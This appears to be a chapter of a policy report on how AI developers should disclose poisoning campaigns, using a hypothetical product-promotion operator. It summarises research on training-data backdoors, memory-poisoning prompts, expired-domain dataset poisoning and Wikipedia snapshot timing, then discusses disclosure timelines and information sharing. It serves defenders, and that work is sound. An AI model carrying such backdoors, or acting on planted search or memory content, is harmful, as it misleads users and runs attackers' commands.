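Of the disclosures in the table, publishing the operator's name does the most good relative to the harm. Halvern learns only that it has been identified, while everyone else learns whose claims to distrust. The main drawback is that Halvern may abandon accounts that the developer was quietly watching. Microsoft did nearly the opposite with the memory prompts, publishing its detection queries but not the companies' names.

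### How quickly an operator can check its own work

Live search gives an operator fast feedback. After publishing a fake laboratory report, Halvern can ask the assistant fifty times which water filter to buy and count how often the report appears among the sources. Thomas Germain's hot dog claim took less than a day to appear. If the developer blocks Halvern's site, Halvern can see the citations stop. A developer that doesn't disclose whether such a campaign worked therefore hides very little from Halvern and mostly keeps the information from users.

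However, Halvern can't see how many users asked about water filters and got an answer that relied on the fake report. Only the developer knows that number. A contractor who charges by results would want it, so a developer might prefer to publish a range.

Memory poisoning is similar. Halvern can click its own "Summarize with AI" button, wait a week, and ask the assistant on a test account about filters. It can also count how many readers clicked the button, but not how many of their assistants saved the instruction.

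An operator that targets training data may wait months for a result and then be unable to interpret it. Suppose Halvern posts comments in March and a new model comes out in November. If the model recommends Halvern slightly more often than the previous one did, the comments might be the reason, or the developer might have changed something else. Halvern has no copy of the model trained without its comments to compare. It also doesn't know which comments entered the training set. At the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated, about 13 out of 10,000 pages would. If the developer published the addresses of those 13 pages, Halvern would learn which kinds of site to concentrate on, which might spare it most of the other 9,987 attempts.

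Simply confirming that the comments had worked would also help, since Halvern has to decide whether to pay for another year of them.

The wait protects less against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, because the attacker can test the backdoor by typing the trigger into the new model the day it is released. Confirmation from a disclosure is therefore most useful to operators who want to shift ordinary answers slightly, such as propaganda networks and companies like Halvern.

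### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute faced the same question about what to publish when they released *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents in the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text, so the attacker would have to plant more of it.

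The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest models. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. It mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination of model size, text amount and poison count three times. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

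To measure success, the team gave the models 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what they wrote, which is a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 means noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents the increase passed 200 at every size, while 100 documents were not enough to poison any model reliably. For the largest models, 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens:

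420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016% of the training data

The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text gave them no protection. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When it trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only if they came with a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

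This is strong evidence about a simple attack. The team chose gibberish because they could measure the effect without tuning the model, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic tuning. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in the team's study was much smaller than frontier models, and that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

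The study is even less informative about Halvern, which wants to influence answers to ordinary questions about water filters and so doesn't need a trigger. Subtle changes could also be harder to catch. One interviewee told Fortune (2025) that it is fairly easy to notice that a model has stopped responding, but harder to notice that it has become less helpful to certain people.

### Later work on whether backdoors last

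*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) followed a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process. The team poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program when a request mentioned a folder path containing the word "anthropic".

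When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did so on 51.9% of the prompts and the smallest model on 13.1%. The poisoning was not apparent from general benchmarks, on which the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

That dose amounts to roughly half a million documents. The team also tried much smaller doses with a different trigger, an unusual string that the attacker has to insert. The attack succeeded 20% of the time at the full dose and 1.4% of the time with 2,500 documents. Each figure comes from a single training run. The result shows that a backdoor can survive clean tuning, but it doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor of this kind.

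*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that further training on clean human preferences disabled a backdoor the team had planted during tuning. One possible reason for the difference is that this backdoor made models answer harmful requests, which the clean preferences trained them not to do. The same kind of preference data would not have covered how the agents handled folder paths.

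### Publishing despite the risk of imitation

The 250-document study acknowledged that its findings might encourage people to try poisoning. Anthropic gave several reasons for publishing anyway. One is that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to plant the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Another is that developers who look only for poison in bulk might be caught unprepared by an attack they thought was impossible. The researchers also withheld their code and data, and pointed out that others had already described the attack. UK AISI wanted publication to prompt others to protect their models.

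Anthropic also argued that the number helps attackers less than it seems, because their main difficulty is getting any chosen text into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could simply make that page longer. The estimate by Graf and colleagues of one success per 750 pages supports this argument. At that rate, an attacker would have to post comments on nearly 190,000 pages to place 250 comments, and most comments are far shorter than the study's documents.

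The argument about who moves first is good for training data but weak for live search, where an operator can change its web pages within hours of reading a report. It also assumes that developers can find the planted documents when they look for them, which NIST doubts.

At least one group took inspiration from the study. Poison Fountain, the project that feeds faulty code to AI crawlers, appeared about three months later. The Register reported that it "was inspired by" the paper, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. The Register's summary, that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality, isn't quite accurate, because the study's poisoned models worked normally until the trigger appeared. Poison Fountain aims to make models write worse code in general, and the study gives no reason to think that a few hundred files could do that.

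Publication led to imitation, but nobody has shown that the imitators damaged a model. The benefits are just as hard to measure. Later researchers built on the study, but there is no public record of a developer catching a real attack because of it.

The same researchers can end up on different sides of this decision. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on the 2025 study, whose team kept its code private. They also worked on the 2026 study of agents, and that team released its code for a more dangerous attack.

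### What happened after people published software flaws

Software security researchers have counted attacks before and after flaws were made public, but nobody seems to have done the same for poisoning. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang's *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006) used 14 honeypots (decoy computers with no real users) to record attacks on 328 software flaws in nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. It compared attacks on flaws that were already public with attacks on flaws that were still secret.

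In the simplest comparison, publishing a flaw before a fix was available added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Releasing a fix for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48. Releasing a fix for a secret flaw, which also reveals the flaw, added 0.25, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The 0.74 averages eight comparisons between one period and the next. The first three account for all of it, and in the other five publication made almost no difference on average. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks during the study. When the team adjusted for differences between individual flaws, publication added only about 0.11 attacks a day, and fixes for public flaws appeared to increase attacks by 0.17. Fixes reduced attacks again once the team also accounted for how long each had been available. The evidence that publication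 attracts attackers is fairly consistent, but these figures are too uncertain to use in a forecast.

More surprisingly, the first attack came sooner when there was a fix, an average of 16 days after publication rather than 40. Arora and colleagues conclude that attackers learn what was wrong from the fix itself.

For *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra used a log of 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms to compare flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately to the software's maker or to security companies. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread to more of the potential targets, but the total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended sooner. In their summary for the LSE Business Review, they explain that publicity also speeds up defences, and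 attackers move on when an attack stops working. They warn against concluding that limited disclosure is better.

Other work supports the idea that publicity speeds up repairs. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Arora, Telang and two others, which found that software makers released fixes earlier when somebody disclosed the flaw early.

A simple model by Arora and colleagues helps to explain why attacks might start and end sooner:

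profit = ρ × k × n × (1 − θ) − c × k − C₀

Suppose an attacker can launch 1,000 attacks (k) at $1 each (c). Half of all targets have the flaw (n), 20% of those have fixed it (θ), and each success is worth $10 (ρ). The attacks would bring in $10 × 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 = $4,000 and cost $1,000 to launch. If the method also costs $3,500 to develop (C₀), the attacker would lose $500 and so would not attack.

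Publication might reduce the development cost to $500, which turns the loss into a profit of $2,500, so attacks begin. But people also learn from the publication that they should install the fix. Once 90% of the vulnerable targets have done so, the same 1,000 attacks bring in only $500, less than the $1,000 they cost to launch, so the attacks stop.

### What carries over to poisoning

Software remains open to attack after a fix comes out because millions of people have to install it. A developer that runs its own assistant can block a Halvern page or delete a planted memory for everyone at once. In the model above, θ would go from 0 to 1 for that assistant in a day. Publishing after such a fix should therefore be safer for that developer's own users than publishing after a software fix.

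Other developers are then like people who haven't installed the fix. If one developer explains how it stopped Halvern's fake reports, Halvern learns what to try on assistants that lack the same defence. Models that people download and run themselves pose a similar problem, because their developer can't withdraw every copy. Poisoned training data is harder to fix in any case, since removing its effect may require further training.

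The studies' figures don't apply to attempts to poison or steer AI models. A honeypot records automated attacks that anyone can repeat with a copied tool, but it misses attacks aimed at a particular organisation. A propaganda network that has spent years publishing in dozens of languages probably won't stop because one assistant blocks it. The studies also count attacks rather than measure damage, and an early attack on an unprepared target can do more harm than several later ones that fail.

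### A rule for each detail

A developer doesn't have to publish or withhold a report as a whole. It can decide about each detail separately, and publish the detail if the harm it lets defenders avert exceeds the harm it helps attackers cause:

publish if D > p × A

D is the harm that defenders can avert because the detail is public. It should exclude any harm that a private message to other developers would avert. A is the extra harm that attackers could cause if they knew the detail, and p is the chance that they wouldn't have found it anyway. p is often low for live search and high for training data.

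The first example is a list of domains, with invented numbers. The developer has found 30 of the 40 sites that carry Halvern's fake tests. Those 30 sites cause smaller assistants to give 10,000 misleading answers a month, and the developer has no private way to reach the companies that make those assistants. If the developer publishes the list, the assistants responsible for 60% of those answers will block the sites. The block will work for three months, until Halvern has moved everything to new addresses.

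D = 10,000 × 0.6 × 3 = 18,000 misleading answers averted

The list also shows Halvern which ten sites the developer missed. Halvern moves its best material there, which produces 4,000 more misleading answers. It might have learned the same thing by checking which of its sites assistants still cited, so p is 0.5.

p × A = 0.5 × 4,000 = 2,000

The developer should publish the list, even if it has overestimated the benefit by a factor of eight.

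One filter that protects the training data rejects a page if more than five accounts, all less than a month old, have posted the same sentence there. This prevents 30,000 misleading answers over the life of the next model. If operators knew the exact rule, they could adjust their accounts and wording, and two-thirds of that protection would disappear, so A is 20,000. Halvern would struggle to discover the rule by experiment, because it gets so little feedback from training, so p is 0.9. Other developers could copy the rule, but it would soon stop working for them too, so D is only 2,000.

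p × A = 0.9 × 20,000 = 18,000

The developer should keep its exact filtering rule to itself. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in which spies break into a developer's systems, learn how its data filters work, and fill public code repositories with material that will get through. If the developer published the rule, the spies would not need to break in to learn it.

The answer could be different if the same filter protected live search, because Halvern could keep trying pages until one got through. Once the chance that Halvern needed the published rule fell below 10%, secrecy would do more harm than good. As a middle option, the developer could say that its filter looks for repeated text from new accounts without giving the thresholds. Other developers would learn the method, but Halvern would still have to guess the numbers.

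A backdoor's trigger is harder to judge because other developers need it to search their data and test their models, but anyone who knows it can use the backdoor. Ordinary tests may not reveal the backdoor without it. The developer would do best to fix or withdraw the model before publishing the trigger. If people have already downloaded the model, some copies will remain exposed, but the people using them also need to know what to look for.

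The rule's obvious weakness is that the developer supplies the numbers. A company that would prefer silence for commercial reasons can easily persuade itself that attackers would learn a lot. Writing down the estimates for each detail would at least let a vetted researcher challenge them later. The rule should also weight misleading answers by how much harm they do, because advice that leaves lead in a family's water is worse than a bad restaurant recommendation.

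### Operators who want the publicity

Some attackers would be as satisfied with attention as with information, which the rule so far does not account for. A contractor, for example, can show press coverage to its client, and groups that poison models as a protest or a joke can use it to recruit.

News coverage tends to help attackers by exaggerating what poisoning can do. Gray reported on the Reddit poison groups under a headline about them "lobotomising" AI systems, but the article opens with a single success, a false DuckDuckGo summary about Donald Trump. Writers have also exaggerated the 250-document study. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that it suggested a small number of samples could poison models "of any size", although the study tested no model above 13 billion parameters. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026), a feature published on 4 December, came with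 a summary stating that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model, with no mention of gibberish, triggers or the size of the models.

A developer can counter exaggerated claims about an attack by publishing the effect it measured. Suppose a contractor charged Halvern $100,000 and now tells other companies that it can make chatbots recommend their products. The developer could report that it found the fake tests in its search logs, reran the affected questions without them, and estimated that they had changed 400 answers before it blocked the sites. By that estimate, Halvern paid $250 for each changed answer, and the contractor's next client can do the same calculation. If the developer says nothing, nobody can check the contractor's claim, because only the developer has the logs.

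A vague report may be worse than either. A developer that writes "We disrupted a sophisticated campaign targeting our model" tells the contractor's clients that the contractor is sophisticated and leaves them to imagine the results. If the effect is untested, the developer should say so in the same sentence that names the campaign, because a journalist can easily drop a caveat that appears later.

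This reply is weaker for campaigns that do change a lot of answers, because publishing the measured effect would advertise that they work. If the campaign targeted training data, publication would also give the operator the confirmation it had been waiting for. The developer could remove the effect before publishing and give its size as a range, such as "between 1% and 5% of answers about water filters". Developers shouldn't publish only the failures. If they did, operators would soon notice, and any operator whose campaign went unannounced would have reason to think it had worked.

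## Deciding whom to notify first and when to publish

A developer that has decided which details to publish must still choose when to publish them and whom to tell first. People who find flaws in software face the same choice. They usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they first tell those who can fix the flaw, then tell the public after a fix or a deadline.

### How it works for software

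Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a photo app that lets an attacker take over a phone.

1. The researcher sends the app's maker, known as the vendor, a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks whether the flaw is real.
3. The vendor writes a fix and releases it, while both sides keep the details secret.
4. The researcher publishes the details, so that users know why they need the fix and other companies can look for the same mistake.
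5. If no fix has arrived by a date set at the start, the researcher publishes anyway.

CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a finder who keeps asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one". CERT/CC is the centre at Carnegie Mellon University accused by NGSS of passing on NGSS's reports. It has coordinated disclosures since 1988 and can help when a vendor doesn't answer or a flaw affects several vendors.

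The deadlines differ between organisations. CERT/CC adopted the oldest of those below in October 2000, in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (CERT/CC, 2000). Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, changed its rules on 13 November 2026 (Silvanovich, *Policy and Disclosure*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic shortened the deadlines for flaws it finds in other people's software (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

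| | Ordinary flaw | Flaw that attackers are already using | Reasons to wait longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner, with no fixed number | The fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | 7 days | Rare exceptions, such as some hardware flaws |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days if serious, otherwise 45 | 7 days | Software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure |

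For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when to publish flaws. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came, so the researchers adopted deadlines. By July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline and had published only 95, or 4.5%, without a fix. One vendor's response time improved by 40%. Some of that speed may have come from delaying work on other people's reports, since Project Zero acknowledges that certain vendors prioritize its flaws over those without a deadline.

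Deadlines are getting shorter because AI has made it harder to keep a flaw secret. Silvanovich writes that attackers can find the same flaw sooner, and can work out what was wrong from a fix almost immediately. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* gives a recent example of the first problem, involving critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The security company Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, found it independently. OpenAI then helped companies such as Cloudflare prepare protections before anything became public. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the resulting plan for future cases, in which the software's maintainers decide who learns first.

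### Who can fix a poisoned model

This procedure assumes that a flaw has an owner, and that the owner can write a patch. Poisoning often involves several parties, none of whom can fix everything. In the Halvern case, they would be:

| Where the material sits | Who can take it down | Who can stop it affecting answers | What that involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages found by live search | The site or content platform | The assistant's developer | Dropping the pages from search results |
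| An assistant's memory | The user or the developer | The user or the developer | Deleting the entry |
| A public tuning dataset | The dataset's maintainer | Every developer that used the dataset | Removing the examples and tuning again |
| Pretraining data | The sites with the comments | Every developer that collected the comments | A better filter for the next model, and further training or retraining for the current one |

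If the developer blocks Halvern's fake laboratory reports, it protects only its own users. If a content platform deletes the reports, that protects everyone, but it doesn't help models already trained on them. The developer therefore has to notify people who have no contract with it and may never have heard of it.

It can also be hard to say when a poisoned model is fixed. Further training might reduce Halvern's advantage from five percentage points to one without removing it. Project Zero had a milder version of this problem with software, and often exchanged several messages with a vendor about whether a flaw counted as fixed. Under its new policy it still tracks fixes, but publishes on the deadline whether or not the flaw is fixed. That is a good rule for poisoning too, because otherwise a developer could postpone publication for as long as any trace of the effect remained.

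Secrecy is also less useful here than it is for a software flaw. A vendor keeps a flaw quiet so attackers don't learn about it before the fix, but Halvern already knows what it planted. The developer can leave out details that would help imitators without delaying the whole report.

Most poisoning cases also resemble the third column of the first table more than the second. A developer that finds Halvern's reports in its search logs has found an attack in progress, for which Google and Anthropic both allow only seven days. The comparison is weaker for training data, because Halvern's comments may sit in a corpus for months before the developer releases a model trained on them. The developer may therefore have time to remove them before they reach any user.

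Backdoors call for more caution. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw does little harm, because an attacker typically has to combine it with several others and do a lot more work. An attacker who learns a backdoor's trigger can use it without that work.

### What happened when researchers told dataset hosts

The best-documented case of notifying hosts involved a weakness that nobody was known to have exploited. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten datasets used to train image models. Because of cost and copyright, the maintainers distribute lists of web addresses instead of images, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains. Anyone can buy such a domain and put a different image at the listed address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will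 get the new image.

An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images, for $60 a year. Earlier research had found that this share was enough for some attacks. The team bought a few expired domains for each dataset to see whether people still requested the images, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The team's server returned an error message instead of an image, so nobody received poisoned data. The team also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already tried this and found none.

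The team told the maintainers of all ten datasets and recommended that they publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, have since added hashes. Two older ones already had them, but most download tools ignored them. COYO-700M and VGG Face still lack an adequate check. The team also added an option to verify hashes to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three-quarters of the requests it had seen, which made the check available to users of many datasets.

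Some hosts might be reluctant to adopt the fix because it would discard many usable images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing, but a strict check would reject them all. Notification also didn't change what others did, since three datasets released after the paper first came out didn't include hashes.

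The team also found a weakness in Wikipedia, which many language models train on. Wikipedia discourages crawlers from copying its live pages and releases snapshots of the encyclopedia instead. It started a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could insert false text shortly before Wikipedia copied an article. Even if editors removed the text within the hour, it would stay in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, assuming that nothing else, such as a ban on the attacker's accounts, stopped the attacker.

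The paper suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. It estimated that editors would catch 90% of malicious edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the paper came out, but the paper does not report that they changed anything.

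Private notice worked for most of the datasets but had no reported effect on the snapshots. Neither Wikimedia nor the dataset maintainers had built the models at risk, and nothing in the paper suggests that the team gave any of them a deadline. During a live campaign, a developer would need to say when it planned to publish.

### When the finder is also the vendor

Carlini and colleagues were outsiders, so they could have published regardless of what the maintainers did. A developer that finds Halvern in its own logs is reporting the problem to itself. Nobody outside knows that a disclosure deadline should apply, so nobody can object if the developer waits a year to publish.

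Project Zero belongs to Google but also reports flaws in Google's products, through the same channel an outside researcher would use. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists every flaw that has passed its deadline without a fix. On 3 November 2026 it listed six, five of them in Google's Android software or Pixel phones. Two of the Pixel flaws had been open for 231 days.

An AI developer could set up a similar team, with authority to publish poisoning cases on a fixed date without asking the product or legal departments. The Google example suggests that such a team can embarrass its employer, but not that it can make the employer hurry. The developer could also change the team's rules or close it.

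A second idea from Project Zero would let outsiders know that a deadline is in place. In July 2025, the team announced a trial in which it would say publicly, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it had done so (Willis, 2025). Each notice names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". A developer could publish a similar notice about poisoning, such as "On 1 March we found planted material in the search results our assistant uses for product advice. We will publish a report by 31 March." Journalists and regulators could then hold the developer to that date.

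Halvern would learn from an alert this vague that someone had noticed something, but not which pages or accounts had exposed it. Users can't do much with such an alert, though, so the developer should send early notices only for campaigns whose material reached the model.

Developers already apply this sort of pressure to others. Anthropic's new policy gives vendors and maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw that Anthropic reports to them, and brings in an outside coordinator if they don't respond within 15 days. The policy covers only these reports, so it sets no deadline when Anthropic finds poisoning in Claude.

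### When an outsider finds it first

Sometimes an outsider finds the problem first, as Microsoft did with memory prompts aimed at other companies' assistants. Coordinated disclosure can then work much as it does for software, with a private report and a deadline that the developer doesn't control, provided the developer is willing to receive the report.

Many companies that sell AI products are not set up to receive reports of flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 such companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI problems. Among companies that build models, 48% had a policy that mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel.

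Whether a company accepts a report may depend on what the reporter calls the problem:

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden commands in the text a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

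Only seven of the 264 companies mention data poisoning, though six of those accept reports of it. Someone who sees an assistant recommend Halvern's filter usually can't tell whether poisoning caused the recommendation. To that person it looks like a false answer, and most policies that mention hallucination exclude those. Some companies said they couldn't reproduce such problems or patch them directly, which could also be true of a slight bias that appears in one answer out of twenty. An outsider's report would be more likely to be accepted if it included the planted pages and showed how often the bias appeared with and without them.

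Even a company that accepts the report may keep it to itself. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. A researcher who finds a flaw in several assistants therefore has to work out which companies to contact and fill in a different form for each. The shortest forms ask for seven pieces of information, while one has 53 fields.

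Longpre and others proposed a remedy in 2025: standard reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to pass each report to everyone it affects. FLARE-AI, an attempt to build the reporting part, is an open-source form for any kind of AI flaw, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Its first questions are whether harm has already occurred, whether somebody could exploit the flaw on purpose, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material, which the form directs to specialist authorities. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, and a full report can have up to 30. The reporter can then download the result or send it to several recipients at once, chosen from dozens of developers, coordinators and incident databases.

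In the Halvern case, a researcher could use the form to list every assistant that had recommended the filter, attach the fake laboratory reports, and notify all the developers at once. The form also asks whether and when the reporter intends to publish, which would let the researcher set a deadline. The form is less suited to notifying the plumbing sites where Halvern posted its comments. Longpre and colleagues also leave to future work the flaws that spread between models through shared training data, as Halvern's contribution to a public dataset would.

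There is little evidence so far of how well the form works. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. In some sessions, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. The researchers pointed out confusing terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, and the team fixed these. This was a reasonable test of whether people can fill in the form, but the team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. A developer that receives a report still decides what to do about it.

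### A timetable for one case

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer discovers Halvern's campaign in three places. Its assistant has been reading the fake laboratory reports, some users have a Halvern entry in their saved memories, and Halvern's questions and answers are in a public dataset that the developer used for tuning. The timetable below is based on the software rules where they fit, and the other numbers are judgement calls. Any legal deadlines apply separately and may be shorter.

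| Day | Step | Do it sooner if | Do it later if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1 March) | Record the finding and start the clock | – | Never, even if tests are unfinished |
| 2 (3 March) | Save copies of the evidence, then block the pages and disable the memory entries | The answers could injure someone: same day | Staff need a few more hours to copy the evidence |
| 3 (4 March) | Tell the content platforms and the dataset's maintainer, and give them the publication dates | A host is about to release a new copy of its data | The host may be working with Halvern: contact the company that runs its servers instead |
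| 7 (8 March) | Warn users who had a Halvern entry, and publish a short notice without details | The answers could injure someone: warn users as soon as the entry is confirmed | The developer hasn't confirmed whose memories were affected: warn those users once it has |
| 15 (16 March) | Ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to help reach hosts that haven't replied | The material is still changing answers | The host has given a date for removing it |
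| 30 (31 March) | Publish the full report on search and memory | Someone else publishes the details, or the tests finish early | A host needs up to 15 more days to remove material that is still doing harm |
| 90 (30 May) | Publish the full report on the tuning data | The developer releases a corrected model | Publication would expose a dangerous trigger: publish on time but leave the trigger out |

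The day count starts as soon as the developer can prove an attempt. If the developer first had to confirm an effect on the model, it could delay publication by not running the test. Because the filter in this case leaves lead in drinking water, the developer should use the faster option on days 2 and 7.

Hosts are notified early because their schedules may matter more than the developer's. If Halvern had also edited Wikipedia's article on water filters, and Wikipedia still followed the schedule that Carlini and colleagues described, the next snapshot would begin on 20 March. Editors would have more than two weeks to check a warning sent on 4 March, but almost no time to check one sent on the 19th. Copying the evidence before notifying a host also matters, because a helpful host might delete the pages within minutes and leave nothing to test.

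Telling so many hosts increases the chance of a leak. Partly for that reason, Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with anyone but the vendor, while CERT/CC will tell anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution. CERT/CC's approach seems better for poisoning, because the hosts are often the only people who can remove the material. The developer can limit the risk by sending each host only the addresses on its own site.

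Publishing the whole report within seven days would match the software rule for attacks in progress, but would probably leave too little time to measure what Halvern achieved. People can protect themselves without that measurement. Someone whose assistant has a Halvern entry in memory needs to know that an outsider put it there and that the assistant's advice about filters may have been wrong. The developer can tell them this by day 7 and use the next three weeks to rerun questions with and without the fake reports.

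The 90-day limit is the least certain number in the table. The developer has to find and remove Halvern's examples, then retune and test the model, and there seems to be no public figure for how long that usually takes. Poisoned pretraining data would be harder to fix, because a clean replacement might have to wait for the next model. The developer should still publish on day 90, say that the current model may be affected, and update the report when it releases a new one. Users who know about the problem can discount the assistant's advice about water filters in the meantime.

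With a fixed date, the developer will sometimes have to publish before a host has acted. It could then follow CERT/CC, which publishes vendors' statements alongside its own findings even when the two conflict. A developer that extends a deadline should publicly explain why and set a new date. Project Zero had extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases by July 2025, so a developer that extends half of its deadlines is probably using extensions to avoid publishing.

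## Sharing findings privately with other developers and governments

The timetable for the Halvern case has no step for telling other developers, although their assistants may be reading the same fake laboratory reports. The developer could phone its rivals one by one, but it would have to find the right person at each company and get its lawyers to approve every call. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which collects threat information from each member company and passes it to the rest.

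### How an ISAC works

The financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC, opened in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged critical industries to set up such centres. Thousands of banks, insurers and other financial firms in more than 70 countries belong to it and pay annual fees based on their size. Members report threats they have seen, the centre's analysts check and compare the reports, and the centre sends alerts to the other members.

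An AI centre could handle Halvern in much the same way. Developer A finds 30 websites carrying the fake tests and sends the addresses to the centre. A can ask the centre to remove its name, so that members learn about the websites but not whose assistant relied on them. A also attaches a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a widely used set of markings that limit how widely recipients may share information.

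| Label | Who may see it | What A might mark this way |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it directly | The trigger for a backdoor that still works |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation and those of its clients who need it; a stricter version leaves out the clients | The 30 addresses, while A is still collecting evidence |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | A general description of how A found the websites |
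| Clear | Anyone | Halvern's name and a warning about its filter |

Next, Developer B sends in 20 addresses of its own, and an analyst notices that 15 of them are also on A's list. Together the two companies have found 35 websites. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many websites neither has found. A had found 15 of B's 20, or three-quarters. If A is equally good at finding the others, its 30 addresses are about three-quarters of the total:

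30 ÷ (15 ÷ 20) = 40

About five websites are therefore still undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. Neither company could have made this estimate alone. It will be too low if A and B search by similar methods, because they will tend to miss the same websites.

Pooling findings helps even more when companies hold different kinds of evidence. For example, Reddit and OpenAI would each hold different evidence about a fake Reddit review that ChatGPT had read. An AI centre should therefore admit content platforms and dataset hosts as well as developers.

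The best-known evidence that banks benefit from FS-ISAC comes from 2011 to 2013, when attackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic. The US Justice Department later charged seven Iranians and counted 46 targets. The attackers moved from bank to bank, so those hit early could warn the others, and FS-ISAC passed on technical details of the traffic. That probably helped, but nobody seems to have measured how many outages it prevented. FS-ISAC also keeps submissions confidential, so outsiders can't see which members contribute and which only read.

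### Members who take without giving

CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, runs a programme called Automated Indicator Sharing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), participants sign an agreement and connect a server, and the programme then sends threat indicators directly to their security equipment. Companies can contribute indicators, but most come from government agencies.

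In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, found that the indicators often lacked the context recipients needed to act on them, partly because few participants contributed any. In September 2024 the same office reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation was at its lowest since 2017. The number fell partly because one important federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns.

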